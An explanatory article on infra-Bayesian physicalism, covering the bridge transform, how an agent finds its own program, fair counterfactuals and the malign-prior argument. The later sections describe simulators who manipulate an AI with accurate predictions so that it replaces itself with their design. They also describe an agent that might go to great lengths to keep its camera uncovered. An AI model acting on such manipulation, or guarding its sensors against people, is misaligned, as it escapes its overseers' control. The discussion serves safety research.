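The manifest facts can include partial information about a program's output, as well as which programs are realized. Suppose a program can output 0, 1 or 2, and a lamp lights up exactly when the output is 0. While the lamp is dark, α can contain both the computational universe with output 1 and the one with output 2. The program is then partially realized, because the dark lamp rules out 0 but doesn't determine whether the output is 1 or 2.

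With two one-bit programs, A and B, the four computational universes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is A's output and the second is B's. If a lamp lights up whenever the outputs match, α can be {00, 11} while it is lit. The world then records that the outputs are equal without fixing either one. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations, which is unrelated to quantum entanglement.

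A list of realized programs and their outputs would miss such facts. Γ has 15 non-empty subsets in this example, and a list can express only nine of them: four fix both outputs, four fix one output and one fixes neither. Of the other six, two specify whether the outputs match and four rule out a single combination. Whether this universe runs the programs can also depend on their outputs. For example, if the lamp lights up only when both programs output 1, a lit lamp gives α = {11}, and both programs are realized. When the lamp is dark, α can be {00, 01, 10}, which rules out only 11, and neither program is realized.

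If the hypothesis implies that B always outputs the opposite of A, only 01 and 10 remain possible, and a record of A's output is also a record of B's. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in this case, applying the transform to A alone and filling in B's output afterwards gives the same result as applying it to both programs. The agent therefore doesn't have to treat each of the infinitely many programs that do the same job as a separate unknown.

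### Learning more about the world

Kosoy and Appel justify Definition 1.1 mainly by its mathematical properties. They also give an intuitive reading, though it was not their original motivation: programs' outputs can vary freely as long as the facts recorded by physics stay the same.

The bridge transform uses every function s, which is odd. With two one-bit programs there are 4^4 = 256 such functions, including one that changes A's output only when B's output is 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says this choice is not "fully principled", because it ignores that each γ is made up of the outputs of separate programs. The paper's results depend mainly on being able to turn any γ into any other, so they might still hold with a narrower set of functions. The lamp examples need only the constant functions and the identity function.

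Two of the properties concern refinement, which means making a hypothesis more informative or having it describe the world in finer detail. Proposition 2.9 covers more informative hypotheses. If every member of Θ₁ is also in Θ₂, then every member of Br(Θ₁) is also in Br(Θ₂).

An agent that knows nothing about how the lamp works has to include every contribution on the four pairs of output and lamp state in its hypothesis Θ, so the transform rules nothing out. If the agent learns that the lamp copies the output, Θ shrinks to the contributions on two of those pairs, and {0, 1} drops out as a possible α. Learning can rule out possibilities about which programs run but can't add new ones, because any remapped contribution that belongs to the smaller hypothesis also belongs to the larger one. The 2025 version of the transform no longer guarantees this.

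Which programs count as realized can depend on how much physical detail a hypothesis includes. In the example of the lamp that lights up only when both programs output 1, a circuit with a separate wire for each output must have calculated both outputs even when the lamp is dark. If the hypothesis includes the wires in its physical states, every state records both outputs, so both programs are always realized. The hypothesis with only the lamp misses this. According to Proposition 2.10, applying the transform to the detailed hypothesis and then forgetting the wires gives a result at least as informative as forgetting the wires before applying the transform.

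Some details can be added to the description without changing the agent's beliefs about the programs and the manifest facts. The temperature of the bulb is one such detail, if it depends on the programs only through whether the lamp is lit. The agent could generate a plausible temperature from the state of the lamp without running either program, so Kosoy and Appel wanted the transform to treat this detail as irrelevant, and they proved that it does.

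The quantum application relies on refinement. Its physical state combines the outcomes of all the infinitely many possible measurements. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for each measurement separately, and the hypothesis includes Knightian uncertainty about how the outcomes are correlated. Each finite collection of measurements gives its own bridge transform, and adding a measurement can only narrow the result, so it makes sense to keep what all the results have in common.

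The resulting probabilities don't exactly match those in quantum textbooks, but they agree at the extremes. If the textbook probability of an event is close to 0, the highest probability that no copy of the agent observes it is close to 1, and if the textbook probability is close to 1, that highest probability is close to 0. This is encouraging evidence for the definition, because Kosoy and Appel did not design it around quantum mechanics. However, the model is very simple, with an agent that consists only of a policy and a memory tape.

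The transform is also idempotent, which means that applying it again, with the manifest facts from the first application as the physical state, adds no new information. In the example with a total variation distance of 0.3, the new "physical states" are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, and {0, 1} has a weight of at most 0.7. The second application again gives a probability of at least 0.3 that the program is realized. The agent can therefore keep only the manifest facts and discard the original physical state without losing anything it revealed about computations.

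The transform is also continuous when all the sets are finite, so a small change in the hypothesis causes only a small change in the result. For example, if the lamp's probability of being off under output 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the program's minimum probability of being realized falls from 0.30 to 0.29.

With infinitely many physical states, whether a program is realized can change abruptly in the limit. Suppose a dial's pointer is at 0 if the program outputs 0 and at 1/n if it outputs 1. The two positions differ for every n, so the program is certainly realized. In the limit, the pointer is at 0 for both outputs, and the program may be unrealized. Kosoy and Appel expected a weaker form of continuity to hold in such cases.

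### Combining hypotheses

An agent that gives several hypotheses ordinary prior weights could average them before or after applying the transform, and the order matters. Suppose that the lamp copies the output in one hypothesis and inverts it in another, so that the lamp is on when the output is 0. In each hypothesis, the lamp reveals the output and the program is realized.

If the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5 and averages first, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 whatever the output. The average is compatible with α = {0, 1}, just as it would be if the wire were cut. The lamp reveals the output only to someone who knows which hypothesis is true. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the lamp still carries some information about the output. It is off with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1, so the program is realized with probability at least 0.6.

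Averaging can wash out information about computations, but it can't create any. Proposition 2.12 makes this precise: for any weight p between 0 and 1,

p · Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p) · Br(Θ₂) is contained in Br(p · Θ₁ + (1 − p) · Θ₂).

The left side, where the agent applies the transform first, is at least as informative as the right.

Information is lost only because the two hypotheses share the same physical states. If each state is also labeled with its hypothesis, as in "copying lamp, on" or "reversing lamp, on", the two hypotheses have no states in common. The two sides are then equal, by Proposition 2.13.

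Each of a physicalist agent's hypotheses has its own space of physical states, Φ, and there is no general way to average states from different spaces, such as a state of quantum fields and a state of a cell grid. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and averages what remains using its prior weights. This works because γ and α have the same meaning in every hypothesis.

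## How does the agent find itself and choose what to do?

The bridge transform can test whether a universe runs a given program, including the agent's own program, G. G takes a history, the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, and outputs the next action. If a universe runs G on a history h, that universe contains the agent, and h is what the agent has done and seen.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that sees a red room and raises its left or right hand. To check whether a hypothesis predicts this experience, the agent compares the universe in which G outputs "left" on seeing red with the one in which G outputs "right". If the two look different, perhaps because a different metal arm goes up, the universe runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Otherwise, the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to expect a red room.

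In the transform's notation, G(red) is an ordinary program, and it is realized if every γ in α assigns it the same output. If there are more than two actions, several one-bit programs can together encode the action. Eight actions need three such programs, one for each bit of the action's number.

The agent's program, G, therefore replaces the pointer and the decoder in the camera example. A physicalist agent searches with a template, as Finney's search program does, but its template is G, which the agent already has, so the template doesn't lengthen the hypothesis. The input on which the universe runs G replaces the decoded image.

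### How a program gets its own code

The search works only if the agent knows G. A program that contained a full copy of itself would seem to need another copy inside that copy, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It also works in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

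Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the whole instruction, although the quoted part is only half of it. A program can do the same with a stored piece of text and a few lines of code that use the text twice. It can then keep the result, which is its own code, in memory and reason about it instead of printing it.

People don't know their own source code, but a person could follow the theory by carrying out a written procedure that reconstructs its own text in this way. G would then be the procedure, not the person's brain.

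The agent can know its code without knowing what the code will output. If it were already certain that G(red) is "left", its hypothesis would exclude "right", and the agent would have nothing to compare. G(red) would also count as realized in every universe, as any program does when the hypothesis allows only one output for it. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about its own actions while it is deciding.

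### From hypotheses to a choice

Suppose the agent wants the universe to run some other program, P. Its loss is 0 if P is realized and 1 if not. It has three hypotheses, each with its own physical states Φ. In hypothesis A, the universe is made of quantum fields, and raising the left hand starts a computer that runs P and displays the output. In hypothesis B, the universe is a grid of cells, and raising the right hand starts the computer. In hypothesis C, the universe contains only a rock.

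The agent first gives the hypotheses prior weights, here 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and averages their bridge transforms. If ζᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis Θᵢ, the result is

Λ = the sum of ζᵢ · Br(Θᵢ) over all i, with the physical states dropped.

Λ is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, α). Next, the agent considers each policy π, a complete plan that assigns an action to every possible history. Let C(π) be the set of pairs (γ, α) that are consistent with the agent following π. If the loss function L is never negative, the loss of the policy is

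Loss(π) = max over all θ in Λ of the sum of θ(γ, α) · L(γ, α) over all pairs in C(π).

Weight on pairs outside C(π) adds nothing to the loss, just as the weight of the contradictory case disappeared in Newcomb's problem. The agent follows the policy with the smallest loss.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Loss if G(red) is "left" | Loss if G(red) is "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: left hand starts the computer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
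| B: right hand starts the computer | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C: only a rock | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under hypothesis A, raising the left hand puts P's output on a screen, so α contains only computational universes with that output and the loss is 0. If the agent raises its right hand, the screen stays blank. P could still be running somewhere unnoticed, but in the worst case it isn't and the loss is 1, so the agent raises its left hand.

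Hypothesis C adds 0.3 to both totals, so it has no effect on the decision. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a universe in which it doesn't exist. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren and Kosoy, 2025) describes the same effect by saying that the agent optimizes mainly for the hypotheses in which its source code makes a difference. Unlike a Cartesian agent, a physicalist agent doesn't need to assume that it exists.

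The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so this procedure has no step in which it updates its beliefs after an observation. Observations still affect what it does. Suppose one universe runs G only on a red room and another only on a green room. The policy's action for red then affects the loss only in the first universe, so the agent picks the same action for red as it would if it had seen red and discarded the second universe.

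A policy also makes G give the same output everywhere it runs on the same input. If two robots running G stand in identical red rooms, the agent can't choose "left" for one and "right" for the other. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore classes this as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its program. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, would require a definition of "cause" or "time", and the loss formula has neither.

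The formula treats the policy as something the agent can vary, although G's code already determines it. Kosoy and Appel deal with this by also scoring programs. They draw policies at random from a baseline distribution and ask how often one does at least as well as the policy G follows. If this happens once in 1,024 draws, G has a "physicalist intelligence" of 10 bits. No program can have an infinite score, but a program could quine to get its own code, search through all policies, and follow one whose loss is very close to the lowest possible. Kosoy and Appel expect such programs can reach any finite score once someone extends the theory to unlimited time.

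### Which memories to trust

The simplest definition of C(π) includes every pair (γ, α) in which G outputs what π prescribes on every history. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual, and it is the definition one would expect from updateless decision theory. This definition causes trouble because somebody could run G on a history that never happened.

For example, an agent has to choose between two doors, which open only after it presses a button twice. Each press lights a lamp. In world 1, the lamp is red and the correct door is on the right. In world 2, the lamp is green and the correct door is on the left. Picking the wrong door or leaving before the doors open has a loss of 1.

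World 2 also contains a hoaxer, who runs G on a false memory of pressing the button twice and seeing red both times, but never on the memory of a single red light. If the deceived copy picks the right door, the hoaxer does damage that adds a loss of 1. The prior weights are 0.2 for world 1 and 0.8 for world 2.

| Policy | Naive loss | Fair loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right door after two red lights, left after two green | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
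| Always the left door | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 |

With the naive counterfactual, the agent always picks the left door. It does this even after it has really seen two red lights, when left is the wrong door, because the same choice in world 2 would stop the hoaxer. The lamp shows which world the agent is in, but the agent doesn't use that information.

Kosoy and Appel's alternative is the "fair" counterfactual (Definition 1.5 of the 2021 post). For a given pair (γ, α), the agent takes responsibility for its action on a history h only if h meets both of these conditions:

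1. At every earlier point in h, G's action is realized and matches the action that h records. In other words, every member of α gives G that action at that point.
2. h is compatible with γ. In particular, if a computer reported a program's output in h, then γ assigns the program the same output.

C(π) then includes every pair in which G follows π on all histories that meet these conditions. On any other history, G may output anything.

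The hoaxer's false memory fails the first condition because nothing in world 2 depends on what G would do after one red light. The agent therefore treats the deceived copy's choice as outside its control, and the worst case includes the damage under every policy. This adds 0.8 to both fair losses, so the agent picks a door based on the lamp.

If the prior weights are right, however, always picking the left door has the lower expected loss. An agent using the fair counterfactual gives up the chance to stop the hoaxer. Kosoy and Appel accept this kind of drawback because an agent can't learn from experience unless it trusts its memory, and they argue that the naive version therefore allows no guarantees about learning. They haven't yet proved any for the fair version either.

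Condition 1 requires logical continuity, not physical continuity. Filan asked whether sleep or general anesthesia would break it, and Kosoy answered that neither would, because the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. But a memory of doing something G would never have done breaks it, even if somebody ran G at every step.

Condition 2 exists because the agent can use a computer to find out what programs output. Suppose the agent uses a computer to check whether the number of primes below a billion is even or odd, and the computer outputs "odd". In every γ where the count is even, this output is an error, so the agent takes no responsibility in those γ for what it does next. Otherwise the agent would have to plan for broken computers and could never rely on a calculation.

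Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. The only result supporting it when they published it was that membership in the fair C(π) doesn't depend on what π prescribes for histories in which the agent has already departed from π. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the naive version because it is simpler. The paper's theorems hold for both versions, although the exact expected losses differ.

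### One copy or eighty

If one robot in a red room raises its left hand, the manifest facts fix the output of G(red) as "left". The manifest facts about G(red) are the same if eighty robots in identical red rooms do so. The number of copies with the same history therefore makes no difference in the theory. Under UDASSA, by contrast, two copies with equally long pointers have twice the weight of one.

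Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking what would count as a second copy. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies, and they still seem to be two if someone moves them into the same room. But if someone replaces them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to catch errors caused by cosmic rays, most people would call it one machine, even though it does the same work as the two servers. A computer with thicker wires also uses more matter for the same computation, and it would be strange to say that it contains more copies of the AI.

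These examples show that counting copies requires a convention, but the amount of computation could still matter. The boundary between one hill and two is also vague, yet a large range of hills contains more rock than a small one. UDASSA needs no sharp boundary between copies because it adds up the weights of all the programs that locate the observer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids choosing a convention, but as a result it can't treat a universe with ten copies of the agent as ten times as likely to be the one the agent is in as a universe with one copy.

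Copies of the agent with different observations count as separate programs. If a universe runs G on both a red room and a green room, then G(red) and G(green) are both realized, and the policy has an action for each. The agent doesn't need a probability of being the copy in the red room, but its loss function must specify how much each copy's experience matters. The selfish loss function in the 2021 post counts only the best-off copy, while the 2025 revision allows other choices.

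A universe that ran every program on every input would contain the agent with every possible history. Nearly everything would happen whatever the agent decided, so this hypothesis would usually have little influence on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel mention an exception, a loss that depends only on the agent's actions, but consider it contrived. Finney's counter, by contrast, just prints every number. It prints the codes for both "left" and "right" whatever G outputs, so it gives no evidence that the universe runs G.

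Kosoy expected the theory to normally give a single copy of the agent in quantum mechanics, except in unusual experiments that the agent performs on itself. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later gave a counterexample to the general claim that the agent never exists on two diverging histories at once, though the claim might still hold in the limit. The paper also found that a branch sometimes disappears, loosely speaking, in the sense that the highest probability that no copy has a certain partial history can be lower than the highest probability that no copy has any completion of it.

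### When there really is a boundary

A theory that does not assume a boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers when one exists. Kosoy and Appel checked this by translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones.

For example, an agent moves left or right, sees a red or green light, and then moves left or right again. G has five possible inputs: the empty history at the start and the four combinations of a first move and a light. There are 2^5 = 32 policies, and each is a computational universe. The physical states are the complete sequences, such as "left, green, right". The physicalist hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the environment's rule for which sequences may follow from each policy.

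If the sequence is "left, green, right", eight of the 32 policies could have produced it. All eight move left at the start and respond to "left, green" by moving right, but they differ on the other three inputs. When α consists of these eight, G is realized on exactly the two histories that the agent really had.

Kosoy (2021) shows in the second part of the proofs for *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this holds in general. If a history departs from the actual sequence at an observation, policies that fit the sequence can disagree about what to do next, so G is not realized there. If it departs at an action, no policy that fits the sequence takes that action. A selfish agent, whose loss depends only on its own history, therefore assigns each policy the same worst-case expected loss as a Cartesian agent would (Corollary 4.3).

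Corollary 4.5 extends this to an agent with a computer that runs other programs. It assumes those programs are not entangled with the agent, meaning that the environment may depend on their outputs but beliefs about them can't depend on the agent's policy. The proof shows that the transform's result lies between two extremes, one in which the physical world records all of the other programs' outputs and one in which it records none, but doesn't work out which of those programs are realized. Both extremes give the same facts about G, so a selfish agent has the same loss in either case. Both corollaries also assume that the environment never predicts a wrong answer from the computer, so that every history the agent really has meets the second condition for a fair counterfactual.

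The no-entanglement assumption excludes an agent that runs simulations of itself. A Cartesian agent expects to see only what its sensors deliver, but Kosoy and Appel hold that a physicalist agent should also expect to experience the simulations.

The two calculations can also disagree when somebody else simulates the agent in a situation that never arises. Suppose the agent is in a green room, and a predictor decides how to treat it by simulating what it would do in a red room. A Cartesian agent counts only the loss in the green room, say 0.6. But the simulation runs G on the red room, so a physicalist agent also exists there. If the simulated copy has a loss of 0.1, the selfish loss function returns 0.1, because it uses the loss of the best-off copy.

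Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and expect that agents with unselfish loss functions can avoid it. For selfish agents, they suggest considering a predictor that stops each simulation once it has its answer. If a copy's history stops early, their selfish loss function assigns it the loss of the worst possible continuation. The simulated copy would then no longer be the best off, and the loss would again be 0.6.

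## Which mistakes of a location-charging prior does the transform avoid?

A bridge rule makes a hypothesis longer, and it also gives the hypothesis a short way to refer to the agent's own camera, because once a program has calculated the pixel values, any later line of code can use them. Kosoy and Appel think this distorts what a Cartesian agent believes about the laws of nature, its own origins and the chance that somebody is simulating it.

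### A towel over the camera

Kosoy asked Filan to imagine that someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. Under ordinary physics, nothing else important happens. Under a rival hypothesis, the same physics holds until every pixel is black, and then the fine-structure constant changes. This constant sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, so a different value would change all of chemistry.

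A Cartesian hypothesis already contains code for the pixels, so the exception needs only a test for blackness and a new value for the constant. A physicalist hypothesis has no pixel values, so a law with this exception would first have to pick out the agent's camera from everything else in the universe. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would make the law longer by about the length of the agent's own source code. In the table, the source code length of 100,000 bits and the two smaller figures are assumptions.

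| Added code | Cartesian hypothesis (bits) | Physicalist hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the agent's camera | 0 | 100,000 |
| Test whether every pixel is black | 12 | 12 |
| New value of the constant | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 100,020 |

Relative to ordinary physics, the exception has a weight of about one millionth for the Cartesian agent and 2^−100,020 for the physicalist agent. The physicalist agent's penalty might be smaller than this, because coordinates can be shorter than source code. In the earlier camera example, a pointer and a decoder picked out the chip in 12,437 bits, and a law of physics could use the same method. That would bring back the bridge rule, but only in hypotheses whose laws depend on the agent, and the exception's relative weight would then be 2^−12,457, which is still far too small to affect any decision.

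The figure of a millionth covers only one of the things that might follow a black image, a different constant. The weights of all possible continuations can add up to as much as one, so with a 12-bit test, the hypotheses in which something strange happens could together have up to 1/4,096 of the weight of ordinary physics. No observation can lower that share before the first black image, because until then these hypotheses make the same predictions as ordinary physics. If some of them predict a catastrophe thousands of times worse than any everyday loss, the agent might go to great lengths to keep its camera uncovered.

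If a towel covered the camera once without harm, that would refute all of them. But the agent would have the same worry about the first all-white image and the first all-red one, and it can't safely test an event it might not survive. Kosoy and Appel conclude that Cartesian reasoning is biased toward the observer, because it treats an event as simple if the camera's image of it is simple. The laws of physics don't treat cameras specially, and Kosoy called a law that depended on one "extremely contrived".

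The same problem would return if every physicalist hypothesis included a translation from its physical states into the things the agent values. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a hypothesis that already has code for finding paperclips needs few extra bits to make the fine-structure constant double when all the paperclips are red. This is one reason they define the agent's losses on computations instead.

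### Starting from experience

The towel example assumes that simplicity should be measured from outside, in the language of physics. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), the physicist Markus Müller instead takes "what should I expect to experience next?" as the fundamental question and treats the external world as an approximate description that emerges from the answers.

Part of Müller's motivation comes from quantum theory, which gives probabilities for what an observer will see, while physicists still disagree about what exists before anyone looks. Another part comes from cases in which a complete description of the world seems to leave a question open. In one, a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and later simulate it. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation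 later, and that there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated person wouldn't help, because they would say yes whether the patient had woken up or been replaced by a copy with the same memories.

A physicalist agent in the patient's place would ask whether the computer runs G on a history that continues the agent's own, and the answer is a fact about the universe. Anyone who finds that answer complete doesn't need a separate law of experience. If it seems to answer a different question, that is a reason to start from such a law, as Müller does.

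Müller argues that algorithmic idealism agrees with physics in standard situations. In more exotic ones, it departs from infra-Bayesian physicalism. For example, Müller holds that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the experience of the people in it, whereas a physicalist agent's history ends once nothing in the universe continues to run its program. The two views may also differ on the towel. If simplicity from the observer's side governs experience, then a rule about black images is not contrived, and the small weight that a Cartesian agent gives it may be correct. The towel therefore counts against Cartesian priors only for someone who already believes that the laws of nature do not depend on observers. Most scientists believe this, and the success of physics is good evidence for it.

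### Explaining one's own existence

People favor evolution and cosmology partly because these theories help explain why observers exist. They also use them to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because it defines everything in terms of its own experiences and so can't account for events before it existed.

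How much a hypothesis affects a physicalist agent's choice of policy depends on whether it predicts that the universe runs G. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to ration antibiotics. In one hypothesis, species evolve, and the universe runs G with a probability of at least 0.1. In the other, species never change and complex machines arise only by accident, so the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.0001. If the universe doesn't run G, the loss is 1 under every policy. If it does, rationing has a loss of 0.3, while unrestricted use has a loss of 0.9 if species evolve and 0 if they don't.

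| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Guaranteed probability that G runs | Loss avoided by rationing if G runs | Contribution to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species evolve | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Species never change | 0.5 | 0.0001 | −0.3 | −0.000015 |

The last column is the product of the three before it. The first hypothesis has 2,000 times as much influence as the second, so the agent rations antibiotics. Only the guaranteed probability matters, because the worst case here is that G doesn't run. A universe that runs G on every possible history also has little influence, since nearly everything happens there whatever the agent decides.

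A prior that counts the bits needed to locate the observer already does much of this. If the agent arises by chance with probability 1/10, a program that prints its observations has to specify the right chance outcomes, which takes about 3.3 bits. At a probability of 1/10,000, it takes about 13.3 bits. The difference of about ten bits lowers the second hypothesis's weight by a factor of 1,000, which is the ratio of the two probabilities in the table. In a universe that contains every history, a pointer to one of them would take about as many bits as the history itself, as with Finney's counter.

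Kosoy's claim about events before the agent existed therefore seems too strong. A Cartesian hypothesis can simulate a universe from the Big Bang onward, in which evolution happens long before the camera exists, and its predictions about bacteria will reflect that. A hypothesis whose simulation began on the day somebody built the agent would have to list the state of the Earth on that day, down to the bacteria, so it would be far longer.

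A Cartesian agent starts with no idea what kind of thing it is. Kosoy and Appel point out that a bridge rule for a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to write as one for a computer, so before it has any data, the agent considers both equally plausible. A theory that explains why computers exist gets no credit for this until the first images arrive. Being a computer therefore looks to the agent like a coincidence, which leaves room for a stranger explanation. A physicalist agent looks only for G, so it never considers being a clump of dust.

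### Simulators in a simpler universe

Paul Christiano proposed that explanation in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu wrote a fuller account in October 2020. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, lists later contributions to the debate.

The Solomonoff prior gives weight to all programs, including short ones that simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, fits into less than a hundred bytes of code, and its patterns can carry out any computation. Intelligent beings might evolve in a universe about this simple. They could discover how short their universe's description is and realize that programs reading bits from its simplest locations have considerable weight in the prior. They could also work out that somebody in a more complicated universe might build a powerful AI that uses this prior.

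If these beings wanted to influence the other universe, they could simulate what the AI's camera sees and write the images into a location that takes few bits to specify, which in Kosoy's example is something like the spins of electrons. The AI could then explain the same images as coming either from a camera on Earth, which requires a long bridge rule, or from the simulators, which requires only a short one.

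The ordinary hypothesis in the camera example had 21,437 bits. If the simulator hypothesis had 21,337, the AI would consider it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Kosoy gave Filan this 100-bit difference as an illustration, not an estimate.

To keep this advantage, the simulators have to get every image right, since a single wrong prediction would refute the hypothesis. But one wrong prediction is all they need if they make it at the right moment. For example, they could lead the AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with an AI of their design, and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the prediction fails, the AI has already replaced itself. Filan described a version in which the prediction is never tested, because it concerns only what would happen if the AI disobeyed, and the AI obeys. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes forecasts would be vulnerable too, since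 people might act on a forecast in ways they can't reverse.

### How convincing is the threat?

The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument "never made sense to me". Cole Wyeth was also skeptical at first, reasoning that if the prior gives significant weight to a simulation, perhaps people should too, but he partly came around in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior "does not expect to be 'running on a computer'", although anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. The agent is therefore more surprised than it should be to find itself inside a robot.

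Wyeth compared the resulting inference to an argument for intelligent design. In that argument, because you could so easily have been a rock, a thinking creator must have wanted you to exist, and you had better work out what that creator wants.

Whether the inference succeeds depends on the lengths of two hypotheses, which nobody can calculate. The simulator hypothesis has to include the laws of the simulators' universe, while the ordinary hypothesis has to specify one planet and one machine on it. The simulator hypothesis needs much less information to specify the location, because simulators have no reason to imitate stars or dust and will simulate only places where someone makes important decisions. Wyeth couldn't tell which hypothesis would be shorter but doubted that the simulators would have a drastic advantage. Their hypothesis would also become less probable each time an important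 decision passed without interference, though this could take many years. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

The simulators also face practical difficulties. They can't tell from their own universe which location a program reads, so they have to guess, perhaps by writing the same message in many simple places. Simulators in different universes may also want different things and push the AI in opposite directions.

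Since no computer can use the Solomonoff prior exactly, readers of Wyeth's post discussed a version limited to programs of a certain length and running time. One reader noted that if some efficient program of K bits predicts the data well, this limited predictor will make at most about K bits' worth of additional errors in total. Another replied that because the bound covers only the total, a hypothesis could predict accurately for years and then make a single deliberate error when it mattered most. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the bound allows such an attack, not that anyone would carry one out.

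*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the Solomonoff prior is not essential to the malignity problem, because a more general argument about simulations leads to the same conclusion. If so, a better way of locating the agent can remove only part of the problem, since a physicalist agent can also consider whether simulators are running its program.

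### What physicalism changes

Without bridge rules, the ordinary hypothesis in the camera example shrinks to the 9,000 bits that describe the laws and initial conditions, and the simulators gain nothing by writing images where they are easy to find. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks remain possible. If the simulators' universe ran G on the agent's history and took 100 bits fewer to describe than ours, a simplicity prior would still give their universe 2^100 times the weight of ours. They claim only that removing bridge rules keeps such hypotheses from being overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Nobody can check this claim by calculation, because they have not yet defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

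Even partly reducing the simulators' advantage could help, because some defenses work only when that advantage is small. Kosoy and Appel suggest "consensus" algorithms. For example, an AI might act only when all its leading hypotheses agree, and ignore any hypothesis with less than a billionth of the top one's weight, a gap of about 30 bits. The AI would then ignore the true hypothesis if the simulators led by 100 bits, and would detect no disagreement. With a lead of only 10 bits, the true hypothesis stays on the list and contradicts the simulators at the decisive moment, so the AI can stop and ask a person.

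Kosoy hopes for stronger protection based on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior, and each knows the probability the other now gives to some event, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aumann proved that their probabilities must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

Cartesian agents don't meet the first condition, because each one's prior is about its own observations. An AI might conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, looking at the same laboratory from a few feet away, has no reason to think so. Kosoy told Filan that she conjectures a theorem like Aumann's for physicalist agents that live in the same universe. If the theorem holds, an AI would believe in the simulators only if its user should believe in them too. Such a belief would sometimes be reasonable, for instance if the simulators'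 preferences explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant.

Kosoy had neither a precise statement nor a proof of this theorem. One obvious obstacle is that simulators might run the AI's program but not the user's. The simulators' universe would then affect the AI's choice of policy, while the user could ignore it because the user doesn't exist there. The AI and the user could therefore give every hypothesis the same prior weight and still act on different ones, and even if they did agree, they could both be wrong.

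Kosoy also conceded that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own, as a hypothesis in their prior. AIXI could not, because a physicalist hypothesis has to contain the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its source code would be infinitely long. But an agent with access to a computer might find that a short program on that computer does the same thing as the agent. Kosoy's toy example is a version of AIXI whose computer can tell which programs eventually stop, which is enough to run AIXI as a short program. Such an agent might avoid some of these mistakes despite its Cartesian prior. Its designers would need a theory of physicalist agents to predict what it would do.

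## Would the agent learn faster without bridge rules?

A long bridge rule gives the true hypothesis a small starting weight, which an agent needs evidence to overcome. Kosoy and Appel expected a physicalist agent to learn faster because it has no bridge rule to learn. In their 2021 post, they also raised the objection that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior should soon learn even a long rule, because a camera delivers so much data.

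### At most one error per bit

The objection rests on a theorem with a short informal proof. Suppose the true hypothesis is a deterministic program of K bits, with weight 2^−K. The predictor averages over all programs, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of data never falls below 2^−K, because the true program alone contributes that much. This probability starts at 1, and each new symbol multiplies it by the probability the predictor gave that symbol.

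A prediction counts as an error if it gives the correct next symbol a probability below 1/2. Each error more than halves the total, and K halvings bring it down to the minimum, so the predictor makes at most K errors, however long it runs.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), or about 0.69K, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same limit. A similar limit holds on average when the true hypothesis is probabilistic.

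A bridge rule of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 errors. In the camera example, the limit is 21,437 errors, and the bridge rule accounts for 12,437 of them. An image from that camera has 8 million bits, so a predictor that guesses bit by bit could make all 12,437 errors on 0.16 percent of the bits in its first image.

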